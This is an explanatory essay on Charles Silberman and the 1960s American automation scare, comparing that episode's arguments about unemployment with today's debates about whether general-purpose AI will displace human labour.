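# Charles E. Silberman and the 1960s Automation Scare in Today's Debates about AI and Jobs

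## The 1960s automation scare and Silberman's answer to it

The automation scare was the American fear, strongest from about 1961 to 1965, that computers and automatic machinery would cause lasting mass unemployment. Charles E. Silberman (1925–2011), a journalist at the business magazine *Fortune*, was one of the sceptics who disputed it, first in a January 1965 article and then in a book, *The Myths of Automation* (1966). Unemployment averaged less than 4 per cent in the year the book came out. Writers on artificial intelligence and employment now cite the episode as a precedent. Others reply that the comparison fails for general-purpose AI, which people can use for most kinds of mental work without building it separately for each. The relevance of the precedent depends largely on what the 1960s sceptics argued, and their arguments differed.

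### Unemployment and the Triple Revolution

High unemployment lent support to the fear of automation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024), the unemployment rate averaged 2.9 per cent in 1953 and 4.3 per cent in 1957. It rose to 6.8 per cent in the 1958 recession, fell only to 5.5 per cent in the recovery, and was back at 6.7 per cent in 1961. In 1963 it was still 5.7 per cent. By then Americans were using about 20,000 computers, as the trade-union economist Ben Seligman noted in *Commentary*, and it was easy to link the machines to unemployment.

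Francis B. Sayre, dean of Washington's cathedral, said automation worried him more than nuclear war, according to *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020). The sociologist David Riesman expected people to have much more free time and proposed a federal Office of Recreation.

Donald Michael (1962) coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation*, a pamphlet for a Californian research centre, to describe the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. He thought it might well be "so different in degree as to be a profound difference in kind". Earlier machines had taken over single tasks, but Michael argued that engineers could now redesign a whole process around the machine. For example, builders would not need an automatic bricklayer if they stopped using bricks, and the electronics industry had automated its wiring mainly by inventing the printed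 circuit. He also expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would think as well as most middle-level people whose jobs required thinking.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum based on this idea. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the socialist writer Michael Harrington, and Seligman. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and production, and the committee wrote mostly about production.

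The committee argued that most people in an industrial economy get the right to consume by holding a job. Cybernated production, it held, needs less and less labour, so displaced workers fall back on meagre benefits and buy little. Firms then produce less, and more people lose their jobs. The country could therefore have the capacity to supply everyone's needs and still leave a large part of the population poor.

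As evidence, the committee cited productivity, or output per hour worked, which had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963. Unemployment stood at about 15 per cent among teenagers and 30 per cent among Black teenagers. Private industry on its own had supplied only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. The committee added that the official count of four million unemployed left out people who had given up looking, and that more than eight million Americans without work wanted it. It concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and that government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

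The sociologist Daniel Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, reduced the committee's position to three claims: that cybernation was a radical break with earlier mechanisation, that technological change was accelerating, and that persistent high unemployment was the visible proof of both. Bell thought the first claim was false and the second was unprovable and probably false. He thought the unemployment was real but that automation had not caused it.

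### Silberman: machines were spreading slowly

Silberman had begun the rebuttal seven months earlier with "The Real News About Automation" in *Fortune*. He opened the article by writing that the effect of automation on employment "has been wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated, principally by social scientists", a line that Jack Ludwig (1966) later quoted in a hostile essay. Bell quoted with approval Silberman's central finding that, although firms had been using computers for a decade, "no fully automated process exists for any major industry in the U.S.", and that there was no prospect of one in the immediate future.

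This argument is about speed, since a new machine displaces no workers until firms buy it and reorganize their work around it, which takes years. The government's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later estimated the delay in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It typically took about 14 years for a major discovery to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps another five for it to have a large effect on the economy. These figures support Silberman on the near future, but they are less reassuring over a longer period because the wait for commercial use had fallen from about 37 years at the start of the century.

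*The Myths of Automation* attacked Michael, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the whole Triple Revolution committee. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary, Silberman found that full automation of any industry was a very long way off, that the blue-collar share of workers was rising, and that youth unemployment came from growth in the number of young people.

Silberman's blue-collar claim is the weakest. The national inquiry known as the Automation Commission reported that manual workers fell from 41 per cent of the employed in 1947 to 36 per cent in 1964, so he could have been right only about a shorter, more recent period. His claim would have been stronger if it had been about the number of blue-collar jobs, which government statisticians expected to grow from 25.5 million in 1964 to 29.9 million in 1975 even as their share kept falling.

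Other sceptics disagreed with Silberman about the causes of youth unemployment. The Chicago economist Yale Brozen blamed the minimum wage. In his May 1965 lecture *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* (Chicago Booth), he said the federal minimum had risen from 29 per cent of average manufacturing pay in 1949 to 51 per cent in 1963, and argued that employers would not hire beginners at that wage. The Commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent a year in the later 1960s, against 1.5 per cent in the late 1950s, so Silberman was right that many young people were entering it. It is harder to say whether their numbers explain a teenage unemployment rate four times the adult one.

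Bell supported Silberman with figures from a Department of Labor study of technological prospects in 36 large industries, which employed almost half of all civilian workers. By Bell's account, computers were unlikely to be used in 16 of these industries during the coming decade, and in six others they would be useful only in the office. Computers might control production in the remaining 14, but eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. That left only six industries open to anything like the transformation the committee described.

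The other figures came from the federal government, a heavy user of data-processing machines. The Civil Service Commission surveyed ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees and found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, or about one in 800. Of those displaced, 77 per cent moved to other work at the same level, and no more than 2 per cent, about thirty people, lost their jobs. Bell acknowledged that the number was so small because the government was growing, and a growing employer can find other work for people whose tasks disappear. But he thought a whole craft might die out in printing, where computers were replacing linotype machines.

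### Solow, Bell and the Commission: spending was too weak

If computers were spreading slowly, they could hardly have caused the unemployment of the early 1960s, but something had. Bell followed the economists Robert Solow, Paul Samuelson and James Tobin in holding that total spending had grown too slowly. This is the demand explanation, and simple arithmetic lies behind it. Output equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times the number of workers. To keep the unemployment rate from rising, therefore:

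required output growth ≈ productivity growth + labour-force growth − yearly fall in hours per worker

Bell assumed a labour force of 70 million and productivity growth of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, firms can make the same output with about two million fewer people each year, so the economy has to create two million jobs a year to keep employment from falling. The baby boom would add another 1.5 million workers annually until 1970, or 2.1 per cent of the labour force. Adding the two rates gives a required growth rate of about 5 per cent. Bell gave 4.5 per cent and did not explain the difference.

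Bell's number does not follow from the premises he printed, but the Commission's version of the calculation probably explains it. Bell and Solow were both members. The Commission used 1.9 per cent for labour force growth and 2.8 per cent for productivity growth, which is lower when government employees are included. It then subtracted 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year for the slow decline in working hours, which spreads a given amount of work over more people. The result is 4.3 or 4.4 per cent, close to Bell's number. Leon Keyserling, another economist who disliked the scare, suspected that even 4.5 per cent was too low, because productivity had lately been rising faster than its long-run average.

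The economy had been growing too slowly, whichever target rate one prefers. Bell counted only three years out of eight with growth of 4.5 per cent. The Commission found that output had grown by 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, and that another 0.4 of a percentage point would have stopped unemployment from rising.

Productivity growth was also the only usable test of whether technological change was accelerating. Bell put it at 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and 3 per cent afterwards. Farming raised the later figure, which weakens it as evidence for the committee. Farm output per hour had risen by 5.7 per cent a year as surplus hands left for better-paid factory jobs, while the postwar rate in manufacturing was 2.5 per cent. The committee's own figure of more than 3.5 per cent covered only three years. The Commission's members accepted that the pace of change had increased, but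 found no "sharp break in the continuity of technical progress".

Others instead favoured the structural explanation, that technology had made some workers unemployable. Seligman's estimate was close to Bell's, with 2.1 million jobs needed each year to offset productivity growth and 1.5 million for new workers, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that extra spending would do little for miners, packinghouse workers and railwaymen whose skills nobody wanted any more. Output had grown by as much as 6 per cent in recent years without producing jobs for the people who needed them most. Bell noticed that conservatives also liked the structural explanation, since a shortage of skills gave the government no reason to run a deficit.

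If machines were making the unskilled unemployable, joblessness should have become more concentrated among them and in the worst-hit regions. According to Bell, Solow's 1964 lectures reported no increase in regional variation between 1950 and 1960 and no shift in the balance between occupations or industries. During the boom of 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates.

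The Commission explained this by comparing the labour market to a queue. Employers hire the applicants they like best first and move down the queue only when they need more workers. Education affects a worker's place in the queue, and total spending determines how far down it employers go. The evidence strongly suggests that demand mattered more than skill in the years it covers.

### Simon: people would keep work beside very capable machines

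Herbert Simon's argument, unlike Silberman's, would still hold if machines improved quickly. Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, expected them to improve very quickly. In a 1957 talk quoted by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), he said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". His best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates this forecast to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*, which is usually cited as the source. The forecast was nowhere near fulfilled by 1985.

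Simon nevertheless expected no economic disaster. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative, as Bell reported in The New York Review of Books in November 1965. His economic conservatism came from comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one task than at others, even if someone or something else is better at all of them. In Simon's example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time therefore replaces a thousand hours of human work if it is spent on arithmetic, but only a hundred if it is spent on dictation. An employer who pays for computer time will use it on the arithmetic, so bookkeepers become a smaller part of the workforce and stenographers a larger one.

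This reasoning holds only if computer time is scarce, and on that point Simon disagreed with Heilbroner and the other signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum, who wrote of "almost unlimited" productive capacity that would require little human cooperation. If machine time were that plentiful, no employer would have to choose between using it for arithmetic and using it for dictation. Bell thought the premise of almost unlimited capacity absurd for America in 1965, when running every factory at full capacity would have added at most 7 or 8 per cent to national output. He had also cited an estimate that a modest list of national goals in health, schooling and transport would by 1975 cost about $150 billion more than the entire national product.

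Even where comparative advantage holds, it does not determine what the stenographers will earn. A reviewer of the Commission's report made this point in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, using the example of horses. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, after generations of growth, and their standard of living was also rising, judging by the supply of oats per head. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and no amount of public spending on oats would have saved their jobs. The reviewer did not expect the same to happen to people, because they can vote, but argued that the Commission should have asked how the national income would be divided between people who work and people who own the machines, rather than how to keep total spending up.

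### The critics' replies

The socialist quarterly *Dissent* answered Silberman with scorn. "Real News and Automated Villains", in its *Notebook*, noted that *Look*, *Fortune* and *The New York Times* had all published cheerful articles on automation within a few days in January 1965, and accused them of distorting facts and misunderstanding the technology.

Michael's letter to The New York Review of Books that November was more damaging. He wrote that the Labor Department had not designed its 36-industry study to measure the effects of automation, and that no study could establish that an industry would use computers only in its offices for a decade. Bell's reply weakened his earlier claim without acknowledging it. In August he had reported "no likelihood" of computers in sixteen industries, but in November he said that the study contained no reference to their likely use there.

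Michael also objected to averages. He borrowed a joke from Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, about a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer who is, on average, comfortable. Michael argued that cybernation was young and firms had needed ten years to learn how to use it, so the damage to particular workers would not yet show up in national statistics. That is a fair point, but it also undermines the committee's claim that the national unemployment rate was evidence of cybernation's effects. Michael's own position differed somewhat from the committee's. In his book he had predicted that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, a word he chose to include people who kept a job but found its content and status transformed.

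Ludwig thought the two camps were talking about different stages of automation. One side warned of the dislocation that full automation could cause, and the other replied that limited automation had so far caused very little. For example, the count of 1,628 displaced federal employees is good evidence about the computers of the early 1960s but almost no evidence about the thinking machines Michael expected by the 1980s. Ludwig's point only partly defends the committee, because its members had also written that the new era had already begun and had caused the unemployment of 1964. The effects of limited automation were the right evidence for judging that claim.

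### The Automation Commission

Congress created the Commission in August 1964 to find out whether technology was causing the unemployment. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers. The Commission reported in February 1966 and considered only the next ten years.

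The Commission sided with Solow and Bell on the cause of unemployment. "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work," it wrote. Machines do put particular people out of work, and technology strongly affects who and where those people are, but how many remain unemployed, and for how long, depends mainly on total spending. The members blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on "passive public policy". They also criticized complacency, though Reuther and four colleagues thought the criticism too mild.

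The Commission's proposals went much further than its diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would give Treasury money to families below a set income, with the eventual goal of putting a floor under incomes. The Commission wanted an income guarantee for people who could not or should not work, and thought a richer country could now afford one, whereas the Triple Revolution committee had wanted one because it thought work was disappearing.

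Unemployment was 5.1 per cent when Congress passed the law creating the Commission. After a tax cut, and with spending on the Vietnam War rising, it had fallen to 4.0 per cent as the members finished writing, and it averaged 3.8 per cent over 1966, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

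## The case for treating the 1960s as a precedent

Writers still bring up the automation scare mainly because the lasting mass unemployment that people feared never came. But one failed prediction is weak evidence about a different technology, so the better versions of the argument also explain, in economic terms, why machines that replace people at some tasks tend to raise the value of other work.

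### How writers use the episode

In 2013, when unemployment was about 7.5 per cent and the press was again blaming machines, Daniel Akst looked back at the 1960s in *Automation Anxiety*, an essay for The Wilson Quarterly. He was struck by "how wrong so many smart people could be". Their usual mistake, he thought, was to assume that current trends would continue. The working week had shrunk by a quarter in the first half of the century, so in 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn predicted a four-day week and 13 weeks of holiday.

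Akst found the 1960s reassuring about the number of jobs, but not about what they pay. He cited an estimate by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent among men who had not finished high school. Akst blamed trade, technology and more competition for jobs.

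Timothy Taylor, an economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist, wrote in 2014 that he sometimes mentions the Automation Commission to people who expect technology to destroy American jobs. They usually dismiss it very quickly, saying that modern computing and robotics have made the situation totally different. Taylor replies that the machines obviously differ, but that what matters is how an economy adjusts to new ones. The American economy has adjusted for decades, with a good deal of local damage and constant pressure on workers to become more skilled, but without a rising trend in unemployment. He accepts that nobody can prove the future will be like the past, but is "highly wary" of claims that it will be completely different.

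Taylor has a point, because people who dismiss the precedent this way are repeating a claim from the 1960s. Donald Michael also thought in 1962 that the new machines were so different in degree as to be different in kind. His claim was premature then, but it may still come true.

James Pethokoukis wrote in *The AI Revolution* in 2024 that the 2010s had brought the biggest revival of these fears "since probably the 1960s". In November 2026, his American Enterprise Institute article *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* described the present as another time of "low unemployment and spiking fears about automation" and suggested that history might have a lesson for the worriers. The parallel is loose, since unemployment was high when the 1960s scare began. Sceptics then could blame existing unemployment on weak spending, and the boom that followed proved them largely right. Today's low unemployment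 rate cannot refute people who worry about AI, because they are making a forecast.

Rikki Schlott (2026) makes an even broader appeal to the past. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott calls history "a helpful guide" to the upheaval that AI threatens to cause.

### Who gets cited

The fullest modern case comes from David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor 2015) begins with "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 *Time* article that Taylor had also quoted, which warned that the new industries, unlike earlier ones, offered few jobs to the unskilled. Autor then quoted the Commission's conclusion that technology eliminates jobs, not work, and, near the end, Herbert Simon's complaint that the "bogeyman of automation" was using up worry that people needed for real problems. Autor thought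 that, half a century later, the evidence favoured Simon.

These accounts omit Silberman. Autor cites Simon and the Commission but not him. Akst discusses Heilbroner, Seligman, Riesman, Simon and Bell without naming him, and Taylor does not mention him either. As a result, modern readers learn about the precedent without its most practical argument, that automation was spreading slowly. Simon and the Commission were optimistic for reasons that did not depend on the slow spread of automation.

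In February 2026, Natasha Sarin, an economist at Yale, made much the same argument about AI that Silberman had made about computers. She said in a New York Times round table, *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?* (Autor, Korinek and Sarin, 2026; summarized on Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog, 2026), that it was unsurprising to find no meaningful job losses yet, because AI had been in mass use for only three years and firms need time to learn how to deploy it.

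In the book chapter *Paradox of Abundance*, Autor (2015) also misdated the Triple Revolution letter to 1966 and offered it as a sign that the Commission's report had not calmed the critics. (He misnamed the group the committee on the "Triple Threat".) The committee wrote the letter in March 1964, five months before Congress created the Commission, when unemployment was still above 5 per cent. The wrong date is unfair to the committee because it makes its members seem to have announced the end of the link between jobs and incomes in the middle of a boom.

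### Complementarity

Autor's argument would hold without the 1960s. Farming's share of American workers fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other technology, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century. He explains that rise first by complementarity, meaning that cheaper or better machine work raises the value of the human work still needed alongside it.

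He illustrates it with a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Kremer named it after the O-ring, the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, production is a series of steps, and the whole product fails if any step fails.

Suppose there are ten steps, and machines do nine of them while a person does the tenth. If each machine step succeeds with probability *m* and the human step with probability *h*, and failures are independent, then:

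chance that the product succeeds = *m*⁹ × *h*

The table compares a worker who succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a more careful one who succeeds 90 per cent of the time, for both poor and good machines.

| Reliability of each machine step | Success when the human step is 0.8 | Success when the human step is 0.9 | Gain from the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.310 | 0.349 | 0.039 |
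| 0.99 | 0.731 | 0.822 | 0.091 |

Careful work is often wasted when machines are poor, because the product usually fails whatever the worker does. Good machines make the same improvement in a worker's performance worth more than twice as much, so an employer has reason to pay more for it.

The person also limits what the machines can achieve. Even if all nine machines were perfect, a worker who succeeds 80 per cent of the time would still ruin one product in five. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this "weak links" reasoning to economic growth and argue that weak links will restrain the explosive growth some people expect from AI. They also estimate that, task by task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so handing tasks over to machines has brought large gains.

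An employer may eventually be able to automate the tenth step too. Suppose a machine can do it with a reliability of 0.95, while the best available worker manages 0.90. Replacing the worker raises the chance that all ten steps succeed by only 0.019 if the other nine machines are each 0.90 reliable, but by 0.046 if they are each 0.99 reliable. Better machines at the other nine steps make a reliable tenth step more valuable, which now gives the employer a stronger reason to replace the worker. The worker can keep the job only by being cheaper, or because the machine is scarce and more useful elsewhere, which was Simon's argument about computer time.

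Keeping the tenth step doesn't guarantee good pay either. Autor points out that if many people can do the remaining work, they will compete for it and hold wages down. His extreme example is estate agents. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti found that when American house prices rose, so many people became agents that the average agent earned no more than before.

### Bank tellers before and after 2010

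In June 2011 President Obama used the cash machine as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. In *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015), Taylor admitted that he too would have guessed that the number of tellers had fallen, but the economist James Bessen had collected figures showing that it had not. According to Autor, the United States had about 400,000 cash machines in 2010, four times as many as in 1995. The number of tellers had risen from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

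Bessen found that cash machines let banks run a branch with fewer people, and between 1988 and 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. Two-thirds of the tellers in 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93 per cent of the original number, so the two changes almost cancel out. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

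Autor warned against treating the case as typical. Deregulation had also encouraged banks to open branches, so the cash machine was not the only cause of the growth in teller jobs. Tellers had also become a smaller share of the workforce even as their number grew.

The growth then stopped. According to the Richmond Fed, the number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile lists 339,200 tellers in 2025, about a third fewer than Autor's figure for 1980, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The Bureau expects there to be 294,500 in 2035.

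The Bureau's explanation fits the ten-step example well. Cash machines took over one part of the teller's work and made branches cheaper to run, which created a need for more tellers. Online banking and cheque deposits by phone then gave customers less reason to visit a branch. Obama was wrong about the thirty years before he spoke but right about the fifteen since, although online banking seems to have eliminated more teller jobs than the cash machines he named.

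People still use the first half of this history as reassurance. *Fears Over AI Stealing Jobs*, an August 2026 article by Stephen Moore in the New York Sun, includes the summary that the tasks left to people "became more valuable" after machines began counting the money. That was true for about three decades. Autor's account has since changed. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that cash machines had complemented tellers "for a while" but that teller employment is now declining, and that machines that first work alongside people may later encroach on their work.

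### Rising incomes and new demand

Complementarity helps people who keep working alongside the machines. Those who have to leave the industry need demand for other kinds of work, which Autor says arises because productivity makes people richer and they spend the extra money.

Whether an industry keeps its workers depends on how much more people buy as its product gets cheaper. If output per worker doubles and customers buy 50 per cent more, the industry needs only three-quarters of its old workforce. Farm employment fell this way, and households now spend a smaller share of their income on food. Health care's share of spending has risen as its technology has improved. When an industry shrinks, its customers have money left over for other things. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but motorists wanted roadside motels and fast food. People with higher incomes also buy more restaurant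 meals, haircuts and cleaning, which computers neither replaced nor greatly improved.

All this requires that people keep wanting more, which several of the 1960s pessimists doubted. Akst recalls that Riesman thought the middle class had already lost "the zest for possessions". Simon had predicted an average family income of $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after the end of the century, or more than $200,000 at 2013 prices. Heilbroner thought such growth must eventually reach the limit of demand, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon answered that, with a little advance warning, people would think of reasonable ways to spend the money without vomiting.

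Simon has been right about spending so far. Autor calculated that an American on average pay in 2015 could have matched the average worker's income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few people choose to do so. But Simon was much too optimistic about incomes. Middle-class incomes later stagnated, so most families have never reached the income at which Heilbroner expected spending to hit a ceiling. And new spending creates jobs only if people, rather than machines, do the new work.

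### The limits Autor set, and his later views

Autor never claimed that any of this was guaranteed. In 2015 he wrote that no fundamental economic law ensures that every adult can earn a living from "sound mind and good character". His optimism rested partly on the assumption that judgment and common sense would remain hard to automate. If machines did make human labour superfluous, he wrote, the main economic problem would be "one of distribution, not of scarcity". Most people live by selling their labour, which commands a price because it is scarce. A society that no longer needed it would be very rich, but many of its members would have nothing to sell. Autor doubted that great wealth would make sharing easy, since in his reading of history it never has. His view of what would happen if labour became superfluous is close to that of the Triple Revolution committee.

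He had also noticed that his colleagues were less confident about wages than about jobs. *Paradox of Abundance* cites a 2014 University of Chicago poll of leading economists. About 88 per cent agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment, but 43 per cent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated, and 28 per cent disagreed.

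In the February 2026 round table, Autor said the evidence so far on job losses from AI was inconclusive. He expected many occupations to have fewer but more expert workers. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued that AI companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars because they expected to replace labour across much of the economy. Autor replied that the companies' success could create value and work in other industries. He said that Silicon Valley had never employed many people itself, but that employment had grown strongly during its rise.

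He also offered a much less comforting precedent than the 1960s: the Industrial Revolution, when working-class living standards took roughly five decades to begin rising. An economy can therefore adjust successfully, in Taylor's sense, but too late for the people whose trades disappear.

Autor discussed with Mounk the comparison with horses that a reviewer had used against the Commission in 1966. He said people are more flexible than horses, own capital and can vote. But many of the gains from capital would not reach people who own none, and this worried him too. Labour's share of American national income, once above 60 per cent, has already fallen by about eight percentage points, and he thought a further fall of 20 points would be "pretty seismic". He worried most about the effect on democracy if most people came to depend on public support without being seen as contributors. He thought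 a world in which labour has no value was a long way off and unlikely, but would not dismiss it.

Others have had trouble classifying Autor. In an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil listed him among "the excited" in the AI jobs debate, beside the investor Marc Andreessen, but with an asterisk. In June, MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) named him as one of 16 economists whose predictions The Wall Street Journal had gathered. Bharat Chandar, another of the 16, reported in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity, but that five, not including Autor, predicted a net loss of jobs, eight predicted no change and two predicted a net gain.

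On 28 June the same newspaper published a debate between Autor, Korinek and the economist Martha Gimbel. MIT's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026) announced the debate. According to MIT News, Autor said there, "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work." He did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". His argument depends on that prediction, because technology can complement workers only if people can still do some necessary work better or more cheaply than machines.

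## The case that general-purpose AI breaks the comparison

In 2015 Autor expected people to keep the work that needs judgment, because programmers must know the steps of a task before they can write them out for a computer, and people cannot explain how they do many things that come easily to them. Autor called this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who wrote in 1966, "We know more than we can tell." Autor's examples were cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and thinking of a hypothesis to explain a puzzle. Automation would leave people with necessary work as long as the paradox held, but critics of the 1960s comparison think it is ceasing to hold.

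### Polanyi's paradox and present-day AI

Autor saw two ways around the paradox. One was for engineers to simplify a machine's surroundings until it could operate by following rules. Amazon's warehouse robots, for instance, carried shelves across a level floor to people who picked out the goods. Donald Michael had described the same approach in 1962.

The other way was machine learning. Nobody can write a definition that covers every chair and excludes every small table, but engineers can give a program thousands of labelled pictures and let it find the statistical pattern. In 2015 Autor judged the results "typically only so-so" in tools such as web search and translation. But he called the tools prototypes and reported that researchers disagreed about how much more data and computing power would improve them. The philosopher John Danaher already thought Autor might be underrating them, in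 a 2015 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

People now routinely use AI for three of Autor's four examples: identifying a bird, writing a paragraph and developing a hypothesis. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that in two years AI models had gone from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some of his engineers. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

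The egg is still difficult for AI, which remains much weaker at physical work in places not set up for robots. Its mental abilities are uneven too. Neely (2026), in *AI came for work that is easy to grade*, reports the software engineer Robert Peake's explanation that programming was exposed early because a computer can test the output and people agree on what good output is. Parenting cannot be graded that way, and a poem can be graded for form but not for quality. On this account, people no longer need to state the rules of a task before a machine can learn it, but they do need a way to tell good work from bad. That is a much weaker barrier than Polanyi's, since people can often recognise good work that they could not explain how to do.

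Autor had also proposed a test of whether computers were starting to replace highly skilled workers. If they were, he wrote, firms should be investing heavily in computers, yet in early 2014 American investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 3.5 per cent of national output, a level last seen in 1995. By that test, the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies are now spending are evidence against his view, although investors can misjudge what they are buying.

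### If labour stopped being scarce

Anton Korinek, who debated Autor in 2026, starts much further back than the 1960s. He told a workshop that for most of history land was scarce and people were not (Korinek 2025, *The Economics of Transformative AI*). Populations grew until an extra worker produced about as much as that worker ate. The Industrial Revolution made land less important, and machines and knowledge then multiplied faster than people, so labour became scarce. Living standards in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. AI could end the scarcity of labour, because a firm that wanted more of it could build another server farm or robot.

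If Korinek is right, the 1960s, the farm workers who moved to factories and the bank tellers are all cases from one unusual period, and they cannot show what happens after it. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) accept that the record of that period is impressive, since 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they know of no physical or economic law that makes the pattern continue. James Pethokoukis, who now cites the 1960s to calm people, conceded in his interview with Korinek, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022), that "past results don't guarantee future outperformance by carbon-based lifeforms."

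Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turned the idea into a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can, which is a stronger assumption than general-purpose AI. In the model, production needs a great many small tasks, and extra work on one is a poor replacement for another. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. If an hour of machine time does as much of an automated task as an hour of human work, the equations imply a turning point:

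share of tasks at which labour stops being scarce = machine hours ÷ (machine hours + human hours)

Suppose the economy has four machine hours for every human hour. As long as machines can do fewer than 80 per cent of the tasks, there are fewer human hours for each remaining task than machine hours for each automated one, so employers pay more for an hour of human work than for an hour of machine time. Beyond 80 per cent, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some return to tasks that machines can also do, and all wages fall to what an hour of machine time earns. Wages plunged at about the same level of automation in a simulation that Korinek showed at the workshop.

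Building more machines can help workers by delaying the turning point. With nine machine hours per human hour, it comes when 90 per cent of tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. But if machines can do every task, no number of them would make labour scarce again.

In Korinek and Suh's model, different assumptions about the hardest tasks produce very different futures. If there are always enough tasks that machines cannot do, wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century. If AI can do every task in five or 20 years, output grows about ten times faster but wages collapse. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once enough machines have accumulated. The five- and 20-year figures are assumptions based on a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton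 made in May 2023. The model can produce either the happy ending of the 1960s or its opposite, depending on whether the hard tasks run out. Korinek and Suh think they might because the human brain has finite computing capacity.

Labour can lose its value even if some human work remains essential. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to switch the machines on each morning. Almost anyone can do this job, so competition for it could push the wage below the cost of staying alive.

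In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if AGI arrives and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. He finds that machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A worker then earns no more than the cost of the computing that would do the same job. Because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not, labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in this future nobody would miss them.

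His figures suggest that the long run is far off. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computing at about 10²¹, from a 2023 estimate. The world's computers therefore equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and even a thousandfold increase would bring them to 100 million at most. This comparison understates what the machines can do, because most jobs do not require a simulated brain, and a payroll program needs almost no computing. But the comparison still gives reason to think that computing will be scarce for some time.

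### Speed, breadth and the comfort of history

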